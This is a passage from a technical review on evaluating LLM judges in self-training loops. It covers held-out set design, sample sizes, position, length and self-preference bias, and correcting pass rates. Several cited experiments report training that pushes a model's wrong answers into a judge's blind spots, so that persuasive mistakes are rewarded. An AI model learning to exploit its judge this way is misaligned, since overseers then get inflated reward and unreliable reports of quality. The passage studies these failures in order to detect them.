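Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade the trained models' answers to 128 questions. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion one and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14-billion one. Since the judge had not changed, the share rose because the mistakes in the answers had become harder for it to spot. On a held-out set of fixed, old answers, the judge's score would not have moved, apart from sampling noise.

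Training doesn't always move answers into a judge's blind spots. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with rewards from a judge whose stated probabilities of correctness had been calibrated in advance. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, even as the model's answers changed. But the experimenters could only learn this by checking the current answers.

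### What old answers can still show

Testing on a fixed set detects changes in the judge itself. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) separated the two kinds of failure in a model that both produces and scores images. They built a fixed set of good and bad images for the same prompts and measured how reliably the scorer ranked good above bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

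When the scorer's weights were frozen, its result on the fixed images stayed at 0.812, but its correlation with three outside scorers on newly generated images fell from 0.76 to 0.18. When the scorer shared weights with the generator, as is usual when a language model judges its own output, training the generator also damaged the scorer, and the result on the fixed images fell to 0.630. A benchmark of how well images match their prompts dropped by 9.4 points with shared weights and by 7.6 points with the frozen scorer, so most of the harm occurred without the scorer damage that fixed images can reveal. The outside scorers were models trained on human preferences, so their scores aren't gold labels, and the proportions may differ for text.

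Testing the judge on current answers can also mislead. Its accuracy can fall because the remaining mistakes are of a different kind, even if the judge is as good as before. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) give an extreme example in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. On GSM8K, they required answers to be both correct and boxed, but used a verifier that scored only whether the answer was boxed. Training raised the share of boxed answers from 42% to 98%. The verifier's ranking score for success on the whole task fell from 0.919 to 0.506, which is almost chance, but its score for separating successes from unboxed answers stayed nearly perfect (0.997 before training and 0.995 after).

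The explanation is a weighted average. If $q$ is the share of failures that do have a box, then

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A$ is the overall ranking score, $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the verifier ranks successes above unboxed answers, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ how well it ranks them above boxed but incorrect ones. A verifier of boxes can only guess at the second task. Training raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96, so nearly all the weight shifted to that task. Even a perfect verifier of boxes would have dropped from 0.922 to 0.519.

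Cieślak and Łubiński limit their claim to verifiers that check one requirement and are tested against success at the whole task. Something similar probably happens to a general judge, though. As a model stops making obvious mistakes, its good and bad answers become more alike and harder for the judge to rank.

A held-out set for a loop that trains the answerer should have two parts, a fixed core of older answers and a smaller sample from the current model. If the judge's accuracy falls on the core, the judge has got worse. If it falls only on the current answers, the original judge can grade those answers for comparison. If the original judge does equally badly, the drop comes from a change in the answers rather than in the judge. In either case, the reward carries less information about the model's current answers, which is a reason to stop or repair the loop. Knowing the cause helps in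 choosing a repair, because replacing the judge won't help if the new one makes the same mistakes.

If the loop trains only the judge, fixed answers are enough to measure its verdicts. But the judge's written reasoning still changes at every checkpoint, and in Liu and colleagues' loop the checker scores that reasoning. They have the judge write four new evaluations of each held-out prompt at every measurement. Nobody has to label these by hand, because the gold labels are attached to the rules. An evaluation that gets half of the rules right should get half marks from the checker. An answer key for mathematics can also label any number of new answers, but each new essay or summary needs its own label.

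### Who labels the answers

The best source of labels depends on the task. Malik and colleagues used a different method for each domain.

| Domain | How the label arose |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | Majority vote proposed correct and wrong answers, and a person checked every item |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding a letter | A program tested the constraint, and a person checked that obeying it had not spoiled the answer |
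| Factual accuracy | Two language models had to agree independently, with spot checks by people |
| Safety | A language model applied detailed rubrics, and a person checked every item |

Zhou's results are strong evidence against using a panel of other models to label the current answers, even though human labelling is slow. Several judges not used in the training graded the 4-billion-parameter model's answers before and after self-training.

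| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 0.651 → 0.906 | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all three must accept | 0.438 → 0.552 | 0.311 → 0.086 |

The strict rule in the last row still passed 55% of the wrong answers in the mildest of three runs, and the average was 65%. If the three judges had erred independently, the rule would have passed 47%, so their mistakes overlapped. Training against one judge had produced errors that the others also accepted. All three judges newly accepted 255 wrong answers, and for 117 of these, none of the judges had accepted the earlier wrong answer to the same question. A panel's labels are least reliable on answers that a loop has optimised against some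 judge, though the panel might do well on ordinary answers.

Using the same judge, or a closely related one, for both training and evaluation is even worse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that a single bias can then raise both the reward and the reported score.

Much of the problem seems to come from showing the judge an answer before it has worked out its own. Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on the 128-question subset. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the other answer throughout.

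This works because a judge that solves a problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 0.07. The judge in the first version had a false-positive rate of 0.719, about ten times that limit, so it wasn't solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions were.

Committing first requires a judge that can solve the task. Qwen3-4B solved these problems 93% of the time as a judge but 21% as an answerer, because the answerer had to reply without reasoning. The two roles would be closer in ability in an ordinary loop. Zhou had judges select among 16 candidate programs on programming problems and measured how far the acceptance rate of the selected programs exceeded their true pass rate. Committing first reduced this gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge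 but widened it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also requires a final answer that a program can compare, which rules out most open-ended writing.

### What a model's draft does to the labels

Liu and colleagues used a language model to draft the labels for SV-HARD, then had people verify each rule. This takes less work than labelling from scratch, but people may accept a plausible draft too easily, as Zhou's judge did with plausible answers. Zhou's experiment tested only models, so we don't know whether the result applies to people. The description of SV-HARD doesn't include the number of drafts people changed, which would have helped readers judge how much the verification added.

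Even a few surviving errors matter, because they all favour the drafting model's judgements. Suppose the draft labels are wrong on 10% of pairs and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, leaving 3% of the labels wrong. Suppose also that the judge's true accuracy is 75%.

- If its mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, it scores 73.5%.
- If it makes every mistake that remains in the labels, it scores 78%.

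A judge that drifts towards the drafting model's errors could therefore appear to gain 4.5 points without getting any better. Label errors cancel out in a comparison of two checkpoints if the errors stay the same and the judge agrees with them as often as before. But self-training changes how a judge behaves, and the drafting model may be closely related to the judge.

Blind labelling is a safeguard that takes little work. One group labels 100 randomly chosen items before seeing any draft, and another group verifies drafts of the same items. Disagreements between the two sets of labels show how often the drafts sway the verifiers. The drafting model should come from a different family than the judge, though the table above shows that this offers only partial protection.

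### How hard the cases should be

SV-HARD contains only rules on which untuned models tended to disagree. The untrained 9-billion-parameter judge got 60.8% of them right. On SV-FULL, which has the same 100 prompts but all of their rules, it got 92.1%. A judge at 92% has little room to improve, so progress is easier to see on hard cases. But a score on hard cases is weak evidence of how the judge does on ordinary material.

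A judge that starts to fail on easy cases is a serious problem, and a held-out set without easy cases can't detect it. Liu and colleagues trained this judge for 200 steps and chose the checkpoint at step 130. From step 130 to step 200, its score on SV-HARD rose from 73.7% to 75.9%, while its score on SV-FULL fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. Since SV-FULL includes the hard rules, the decline must have come from the easier ones, unless the two sets of labels disagree. They might, because a panel of language models labelled SV-FULL without human verification.

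Selection can also create a false improvement. Suppose a judge has a 75% chance of being right on each pair, and the pairs it got wrong become the hard set. Its starting score on that set is 0% by construction, but a second attempt by the same judge would score about 75%, although nothing has changed. Selecting on disagreement among several models weakens this effect but doesn't remove it if the judge's own verdicts were part of the selection. The remedy is to run the untrained judge again on the chosen cases and use only the new verdicts as the baseline.

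Hard cases are also harder to label. If capable models disagree about a case, a model's draft label is more likely to be wrong and the verifier is less likely to be sure, so a hard set needs more careful human work per label than an ordinary one.

The set can avoid most of these problems by combining some hard cases with a random sample of the rest and scoring each group separately. The overall score should weight each group by how common it is in the full body of material. If hard cases make up 20% of the material and the judge scores 60% on them and 95% on the rest, its overall accuracy is 88%. If half of the held-out set is hard, the unweighted average is only 77.5%.

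Another way to make a test harder is to add more wrong answers per prompt. Malik and colleagues put one correct answer beside three wrong ones in most of their domains, so guessing is right 25% of the time instead of the 50% expected with pairs. For a self-training loop, pairs are simpler and match how DPO uses the judge, as long as the order and length of the answers don't reveal which one is correct.

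### How many pairs

For a judge with true accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 75% accuracy, the margin is 8.5 percentage points with 100 pairs and 2.7 with 1,000.

Detecting a change between two checkpoints takes fewer pairs if both checkpoints judge the same ones. Most verdicts will be right both times or wrong both times, and those pairs add no noise to the comparison. Let $c$ be the share of pairs on which the verdict changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and let $d$ be the drop in accuracy that one wants to detect. The number of pairs needed is roughly

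$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,c}{d^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction when nothing has changed. If each checkpoint judges its own separate sample, $2p(1-p)$ replaces $c$, and the result is the number of pairs per checkpoint.

Suppose accuracy drops 3 points between two checkpoints, with 6.5% of verdicts changing from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. About 870 pairs are enough to detect the drop if both checkpoints judge the same pairs. With separate samples and accuracy around 75%, each checkpoint needs about 3,270 pairs.

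| Drop to detect | Same pairs, 10% of verdicts change | Same pairs, 20% change | Separate samples, per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 | 7,350 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 3,270 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 1,180 |

These figures are for a single comparison, and checking many checkpoints on the same set gives luck more chances to mislead.

They also assume that pairs are independent, which isn't true of pairs from the same prompt. A judge that misunderstands a prompt will probably get several verdicts wrong together. If the correlation between two verdicts on the same prompt is 0.3, the 250 rules in SV-HARD, at 2.5 per prompt, provide about as much information as 170 independent ones. With 10% of verdicts changing, a set of that size would reliably detect a drop of about 7 points. That is enough to confirm the 12.9-point gain that Liu and colleagues report between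 the untrained judge and the one they kept, but the later rise from 73.7% to 75.9% may be noise. Averaging four evaluations per prompt reduces the randomness in the judge's verdicts but doesn't make 100 prompts more representative of all the others, so money for labels is better spent on new prompts than on more rules for the same ones.

Whether a 3-point drop is worth detecting depends on how much accuracy matters to training. Malik and colleagues trained one model with 17 reward models. Among the reward models suited to that model, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results. Reward models built on a different base model often failed to help even when they scored highly. A self-judging loop avoids that mismatch because the judge and answerer share a base model. The similar results across that range of scores suggest that a small loss of accuracy on fixed answers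 does limited harm by itself, but these reward models stayed fixed during training, while a self-judge may keep getting worse.

The sample of current answers can be smaller because it only needs to catch large failures. Each checkpoint writes different answers, so this sample mostly loses the reduction in size that shared pairs allow. But the false-positive rate of Zhou's frozen judge rose from 0.65 to 0.89, and about 45 wrong answers per checkpoint would detect a rise that large with 80% power. Getting 45 wrong answers takes about 56 questions at 20% accuracy and about 280 at 84%, though the gap can't grow as large at the higher accuracy.

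### When to renew the set

If there is an answer key, evaluators can sample the model's current answers at every measurement, since this takes little more than running the model. If people have to label each answer, it makes sense to sample new ones only when there are signs that the old ones no longer represent what the model writes.

*VeriFine* (2026), a system for training models to reason about physical tasks, uses a fixed evaluation that a separate judge scores using human annotations. It checks whether progress on this evaluation has stalled and whether the training judge's reward keeps rising without matching progress. When it detects these signs, it builds a new evaluation set for the training judge from the latest model's outputs. It selects uncertain, inconsistent and high-impact cases and deliberately includes both high-scoring and low-scoring outputs.

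Cases of this kind help identify what to repair, but they are poor for estimating accuracy because a judge will do worse on uncertain cases than on typical ones. The estimate has to come from a random sample of current answers.

The new labels must come from outside the loop. Chen and Pan updated their image scorer on current images that it had labelled itself, in five rounds of 2,000 steps. Each update restored some agreement with the outside scorers, but the best agreement in a round fell from 0.50 in the first to 0.19 in the last. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that even refreshed benchmarks can still be contaminated, and it calls for external anchors that are frozen and independent of training. For a held-out set, that means keeping the labelling instructions fixed while the answers change, because if reviewers become stricter between batches, the judge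 will appear to get worse.

Old items should stay in the set when new ones arrive. Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining a verifier only on current outputs could make it worse at recognising mistakes that had become rare, and that keeping examples of those mistakes prevented this. The same mistakes can return when the prompts change or another model writes the answers, and a held-out set without them would not show that the judge had become worse at recognising them. Both the current judge and an earlier checkpoint should grade each new batch, because otherwise a harder batch will look like a decline in the judge.

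## Measuring pairwise accuracy without bias

The quickest way to measure pairwise accuracy on a held-out set is to show the judge each pair once and count how often it picks the better answer. But that count can rise because the judge has started to favour the first answer in the prompt, the longer answer, or text in its own style. Self-training can strengthen these biases, so the measurement has to separate them from real improvement.

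### Showing every pair in both orders

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. To measure accuracy without it:

1. Show the judge each pair twice, swapping the two answers the second time and changing nothing else.
2. Record accuracy separately for the better answer coming first and coming second. The average of the two is the *balanced accuracy*.
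3. Count the reversals, which are pairs where the judge picks a different answer after the swap.
4. Decide before training how to score ties and unreadable verdicts, and use the same rule at every checkpoint.
5. Report the results by length difference and by who wrote the answers.

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 74% when it comes second. After some training, the figures are 92% and 62%. Balanced accuracy is 77% both times. But on a set that shows each pair once, with the better answer first in 70% of pairs, the score rises from 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 74 = 78.2% to 0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 62 = 83.0%. The whole gain comes from a stronger preference for the first position. If the better answer came first in only 30% of pairs, the score would fall from 75.8% to 71.0%.

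Random ordering can still leave position bias in the measured accuracy. In a set of 100 pairs, chance can put the better answer first in 60 of them. If the model is 30 points more accurate when the better answer comes first, that imbalance adds 3 points to its score.

The rule for ties matters just as much. Here is one way the invented judge's verdicts could break down, in percent of pairs, followed by its accuracy under three rules for reversals.

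| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 70 | 62 |
| Picks the first answer both times | 10 | 30 |
| Picks the second answer both times | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong in both orders | 16 | 8 |
| **Accuracy if a reversal counts as half right** | 77.0 | 77.0 |
| **Accuracy if reversals are left out** | 81.4 | 88.6 |
| **Accuracy if a reversal counts as wrong** | 70.0 | 62.0 |

Depending on the rule for scoring reversals, the judge's score stayed the same, rose 7 points or fell 8. Half credit always gives the balanced accuracy, so it is a good main figure to report, alongside the reversal rate, which rose from 14% to 30%. Leaving reversals out is the most misleading choice, because a judge can raise its score by becoming inconsistent on pairs it used to get wrong.

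This effect can be large in practice. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compared its final judge with GPT-4 on one set of pairs and found 64.5% agreement with ties counted as half and 79.3% with ties left out. The two figures imply that about half the pairs were ties.

Leaving reversals out makes more sense in training, because a reversal gives little information about which answer is better. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares each pair of answers in both orders and drops the pair from the update if the verdicts conflict. Reversals can still help an experimenter learn about the judge.

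### Position bias

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes two measures. *Position consistency* is how stable a judge's verdicts are when the answers swap places, and *preference fairness* is how far the judge favours one position. A judge that guesses on close pairs, for example, can be inconsistent without favouring either position. *BayesJudge* (2026) gives counts for three judges comparing summaries, restricted to pairs where the verdict depended on the order.

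| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First position both times | Second position both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

All three judges favoured the second answer, but to very different degrees, so a correction worked out for one won't suit another. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on pairs of chatbot answers containing advertisements. On average, 31.4% of verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the answers was swapped, and even the most consistent judge had a rate of 24.4%.

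According to the survey, position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Sharpening makes a model's answers more alike, so in a loop that trains the answerer, the order of the answers could decide more of the verdicts even if the judge had not changed.

Order can also bias judges that grade one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the score a judge gives depends on the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores and the criteria. Averaging over several orderings of the score list reduces this effect, much as swapping the two answers does for pairs.

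#### What happened in Meta-Rewarding

*Meta-Rewarding* is an early example of a loop in which position bias grew despite a correction for it. Liu and colleagues list an external frozen judge among the loop's sources of training signal, but in the original paper a single model answers, judges and acts as the meta-judge.

Besides showing the meta-judge each pair of judgements in both orders, the experimenters weighted its verdicts. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the numbers of comparisons won from the first and second positions, the weights are

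$$\omega_1 = \frac{w_2}{w_1+w_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}$$

for a win from the first and second position respectively. If the first position wins 60% of the time, a win there counts 0.4 and a win from the second position counts 0.6. When the meta-judge picks the first judgement in both orders, each judgement gets the same credit and the verdicts cancel. A rating computed from the weighted wins then decided which judgements to train on.

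*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does not define its position percentages, but they appear to be the share of comparisons won by the first judgement. That share rose from 44% to 68% between the first and second iterations, and from 48% to 88% when both judgements had given the same score. The rate at which the meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score also rose, from 63% to 98%. After two rounds of judge training, the average grade had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

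The correction balanced the training labels, but it didn't train the meta-judge to ignore position. The meta-judge had no training examples of its own, so its behaviour probably changed as a side effect of training the same weights to answer and to judge. A loop that includes a checker, such as a meta-judge, therefore needs the two-order test for both the judge and the checker.

#### Correcting for position

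*DIAL* (2026) builds order into a standard model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a quality $s$, and the log-odds that the judge picks the first answer are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = s_1 - s_2 + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the position bias. If we treat all pairs as equally hard, we can solve this for the invented judge. Its bias $\beta$ went from 0.17 to 0.98, while the quality difference it detected between better and worse answers went from 1.22 to 1.47. With $\beta$ set to zero, its accuracy would have risen from 77.1% to 81.2%.

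So the judge may have become better at telling answers apart while its growing position bias cancelled the gain. Balanced accuracy can't show this. Averaging over both orders removes the advantage a biased judge gets from a lopsided test set, but not the mistakes the bias causes. Real pairs differ in difficulty, so the 81.2% is only a rough indication. Balanced accuracy is still the better main figure for a stopping decision, because the loop trains on the verdicts the judge actually gives.

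Comparing every pair of answers in both orders takes a lot of compute during training, since eight answers require 56 comparisons. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) arrange the answers in a ring and compare each with the next, so eight answers require only eight comparisons and each appears once in each position. Averaging each answer's two scores cancels a constant position bias, but the result also depends on the answer's two neighbours.

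### Length bias

Length bias can be measured by tracking accuracy separately on held-out pairs where the better answer is longer, shorter or about the same length. A judge that increasingly favours long answers will improve on the first group and get worse on the second. Unlike position, length can be a legitimate clue, since a longer answer may be more complete. Accuracy therefore need not be equal across the groups, and the aim is to notice when it starts to diverge.

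Test items where style points to the wrong answer are especially informative. Raj and colleagues trained a judge and compared it with a much larger reference model on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. Their judge scored 90.8% overall, compared with 87.3% for the reference model, and 86.4% compared with 77.4% on the hard items with misleading style.

A loop amplifies length bias because each round of training moves the answers in the direction the judge prefers. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the average answer more than doubled in length. A judge can also favour shorter answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to write short Chinese essays, with a separate language model as the judge. The judge preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the preference pairs. Although the prompts asked for about 300 characters,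 DPO on 240 pairs reduced the median length from 237 characters to 75.

Removing pairs with a large length difference helped only a little. When Qian kept only pairs within 30 characters of each other, the median still fell to 121, because the conversational style that the judge liked tends to be brief. A better repair was to add a term to the loss that rewards the model for giving high probability to the preferred answer:

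$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - w\,\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the answer's length. At $w = 0.1$, the median length recovered to 156 characters, and the model still beat its starting point in 77% of the judge's blind comparisons. At $w = 0.3$, the median length was 173 characters, but most of the improvement in style disappeared. The win rate comes from only 24 comparisons on eight prompts, so it is weaker evidence than the length figures.

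*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* corrected for length when choosing training pairs. It took the shortest answer near the top grade as the preferred one and the longest answer near the bottom grade as the rejected one. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of the top and bottom bands as a fraction of the range between the highest and lowest grades. With grades from 2.6 to 4.6 and $\rho = 0.4$, the top band runs from 3.8 to 4.6. Average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters over four rounds, but the experimenters had to raise $\rho$ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the last to achieve this, which suggests that the judge still preferred longer answers.

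Cao and colleagues multiply each winner's reward by the length of the shortest winning answer divided by the winner's own length, so a 400-word winner gets half the reward of a 200-word one. Such a penalty would make the collapse worse with a judge like Qian's, so one has to measure the direction of the bias before adding a correction.

The direction can also depend on the task. Raj and colleagues trained a model against their judge with an explicit bonus for short answers. They then tested it on questions in Indian languages, where each correct answer is a short phrase copied from a passage. The median answer grew from 14 characters to 153. Another version of the model fell from 50 to 18 on this test, which scores word overlap with the correct phrase out of 100. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judge prefers elaborate answers to bare phrases, but they haven't measured that preference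 directly. A held-out set made only of chat prompts could easily miss this problem.

### Preference for one's own text

A judge may favour its own text or, as *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* notes, text by closely related models. Measuring this requires pairs with one answer from the judge's model and one from another model. Suppose the judge is right on 85% of pairs where its own answer is better and on 69% where the other model's answer is better. With equal numbers of both kinds, it picks its own answer (85 + (100 − 69))/2 = 58% of the time, while a perfect judge would do so 50% of the time.

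Measuring bias requires gold labels, because a model that picks its own answers 70% of the time might be biased or might have written better answers. A high acceptance rate for a judge's own wrong answers doesn't establish self-preference either. Before training, Zhou's Qwen judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers written by its own model, but a Gemma judge accepted 76% of the same answers. To show self-preference, the Qwen judge would have to accept Qwen's wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, and by a larger margin than other judges do.

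In a loop like Yuan and colleagues', the model writes both answers in every pair, so a simple preference for its own text cancels out. A subtler bias could survive if the judge prefers whichever answer is more typical of the model, which would reinforce sharpening. Self-preference matters more in loops that mix answers from several models, where each round could pull the model further towards its own style. Balancing the pairs by author and scoring each group separately corrects for this in measurement. In training, comparing only answers by the same author avoids the simple form of the bias.

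A judge's accuracy may also change differently on its own model's answers than on answers from other sources. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested its judge on human-ranked answers from Open Assistant and on answers from its starting model, using GPT-4 as the standard for the latter.

| Stage | Agreement with humans, Open Assistant answers | Agreement with GPT-4, starting model's answers |
|---|---|---|
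| Before the loop | 63.2% | 51.5% |
| Iteration 1 | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| Iteration 2 | 66.6% | 55.1% |
| Iteration 3 | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| Iteration 4 | 63.0% | 57.4% |

After four rounds, the judge's agreement with humans was back where it started, while its agreement with GPT-4 was about 6 points higher. The paper acknowledges that the judge improved little on answers the model hadn't written. But the two comparisons differ both in the standard used and in who wrote the answers, so we can't tell from the table which difference explains the gap. The GPT-4 figures also come from 170 pairs, which gives each a margin of error of about 7 points, and they include only pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders.

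The biases can overlap. If a judge's own answers are also longer, a breakdown by author will pick up some of the length bias. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, therefore estimate position bias, length bias, self-preference and the judge's severity in one statistical model. They point out that collecting more comparisons makes the biased estimate more precise without removing any of these biases. With only a few hundred pairs, however, estimates from a model with that many terms may be too noisy to compare neighbouring checkpoints, and the simple breakdowns are easier to interpret.

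### Correcting a judge's reported rate

Sometimes the quantity of interest is how many of a model's answers are correct, and the judge is only a means of estimating it. If the judge's error rates are known, its pass rate can be converted into an estimate of accuracy. With $r$ for the pass rate, and $f_p$ and $f_n$ for the false-positive and false-negative rates as before, the true share of correct answers is

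$$a = \frac{r - f_p}{1 - f_n - f_p}$$

The denominator is the judge's discrimination. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For Zhou's judge before self-training, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.716 − 0.651)/0.313 = 0.21, which is correct. After training, the pass rate was 94%. With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.94 − 0.651)/0.313 = 0.92, but the true accuracy was still about 0.20. The formula fails because, with fixed error rates, a higher pass rate can only mean better answers, whereas this judge was accepting more wrong ones.

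Measuring the error rates again on current answers makes the formula valid again, but the estimate may still be unusable. In one run, discrimination had fallen to 0.059, and dividing by that turns a one-point error in the pass rate into an error of about 17 points in the corrected accuracy. When discrimination is that low, estimating accuracy directly from the fresh labels is better. The correction is most useful when discrimination is high and stable, because a small labelled sample can then make a large unlabelled one informative.

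The same problem affects comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose a judge with 77% accuracy prefers the new checkpoint's answer in 60% of pairs. If its errors are equally likely in both directions, the new answer is better in (0.60 − 0.23)/0.54 = 69% of pairs. If the judge's accuracy on these pairs has fallen to 62%, the same 60% implies (0.60 − 0.38)/0.24 = 92%. For the same observed preference, the correction makes the new checkpoint look better when the judge is less accurate. If training has made the new answers more persuasive, so that the judge's mistakes favour them, both estimates are too high.

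*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses error rates to correct the training signal itself. A fast rule-based checker grades mathematics answers, and a small language model rechecks those the checker rejects. The method uses these rechecks to estimate the checker's false-negative rate and adjust the update. Because the model rechecks only rejected answers, it can't find wrong answers that the checker accepted, and those were the growing problem in Zhou's runs.

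### What accuracy leaves out

Pairwise accuracy depends on which answer the judge prefers, but not by how much. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 4. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But under the group-relative formula, the advantages are −0.66, −0.58, −0.50 and +1.73, instead of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training on this judge's scores therefore makes the second-best answer less likely when it should become more likely. The scoring error would not affect DPO on a single pair.

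The judge trained by Raj and colleagues shows how much can change after accuracy levels off. It learned from labelled pairs rather than from its own verdicts, but the measurement problem is the same. For each pair, it gave a preference on a six-point scale. The experimenters compared the distribution of these preferences with that of the labels using *total variation distance*, the share of preferences that would have to move to another point on the scale for the two distributions to match.

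| Training step | Pairwise accuracy | Total variation distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 0.229 |
| 20 | 81.0% | 0.305 |
| 60 | 81.3% | 0.108 |
| 100 | 82.0% | 0.083 |
| 140 | 83.1% | 0.173 |
| 160 | 81.2% | 0.156 |

Almost all the gain in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, while the distance got worse. Over the next 80 steps, accuracy rose by one point and the distance fell by nearly three quarters. The experimenters chose step 100 for its low distance. They describe the later checkpoints as worse on both measures, but accuracy at step 140 was slightly higher than at step 100, perhaps by chance. If they had stopped when accuracy levelled off, they would have kept the checkpoint with the most distorted scores.

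Total variation distance is only a weak test of *calibration*, the match between a judge's stated scores or confidence and the truth, because a judge could give the right number of strong preferences but assign them to the wrong pairs. A direct check is to group the held-out pairs by how strongly the judge prefers one answer and compute accuracy in each group. Strong preferences should be right more often than weak ones. If that difference disappears during training while overall accuracy holds steady, the size of the judge's scores no longer indicates how likely the judge is to be right, and a loop that uses those sizes is training partly on noise.

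### How accurate a judge must be

In theory, a judge can be useful even if it is only slightly better than chance. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse group-relative training with a judge that accepts or rejects each answer and sometimes makes mistakes. A correct answer earns a reward of $1-f_n$ on average, and a wrong one earns $f_p$. The difference between them is the discrimination $J$, and after normalisation the average advantage of correct answers over wrong ones is $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The share $p$ of wrong answers then changes at the rate

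$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Since everything else on the right is positive, the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is exactly zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. In terms of pairwise accuracy, the threshold is 50%. Above it, a noisier judge makes learning slower but doesn't change where it ends up.

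The formula also implies that a model that never produces a correct answer can't learn even from a perfect judge. To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and corrupted the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when discrimination was positive and fell when it was negative.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a wider range of error rates. The table shows the cases with equal false-positive and false-negative rates.

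| Both error rates | Discrimination | Best average unit-test reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.892 |
| 15% | 0.70 | 0.899 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.869 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.781 |

Even with a discrimination of 0.20, the score was only about 4 points lower than with the nearly clean reward. These runs used one random seed, and the table gives the best score reached at any time, so it doesn't show any later decline. The paper also varied the two error rates separately, but cautions that the results don't show whether accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting correct ones.

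These results are encouraging for the use of noisy judges, but they depend on the noise being random. Zhou's judge had positive discrimination throughout, but the model's accuracy didn't improve. A judge that grades its own model's answers tends to repeat the same mistakes, and the model can learn to exploit them during training.

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of obvious mistakes and 95% of persuasive mistakes. At first, 30% of answers are correct, 56% contain an obvious mistake and 14% a persuasive one. The average false-positive rate is 27%, so discrimination is high, at 0.63. We then apply the ideal update from the discussion of sharpening, which multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where the reward $r$ is the judge's acceptance rate for that type of answer and $\beta = 0.2$.

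| Round | Correct | Obvious mistake | Persuasive mistake | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 56% | 14% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 61% | 2% | 37% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 56% | 0% | 43% | −0.05 |
| 3 | 50% | 0% | 50% | −0.05 |

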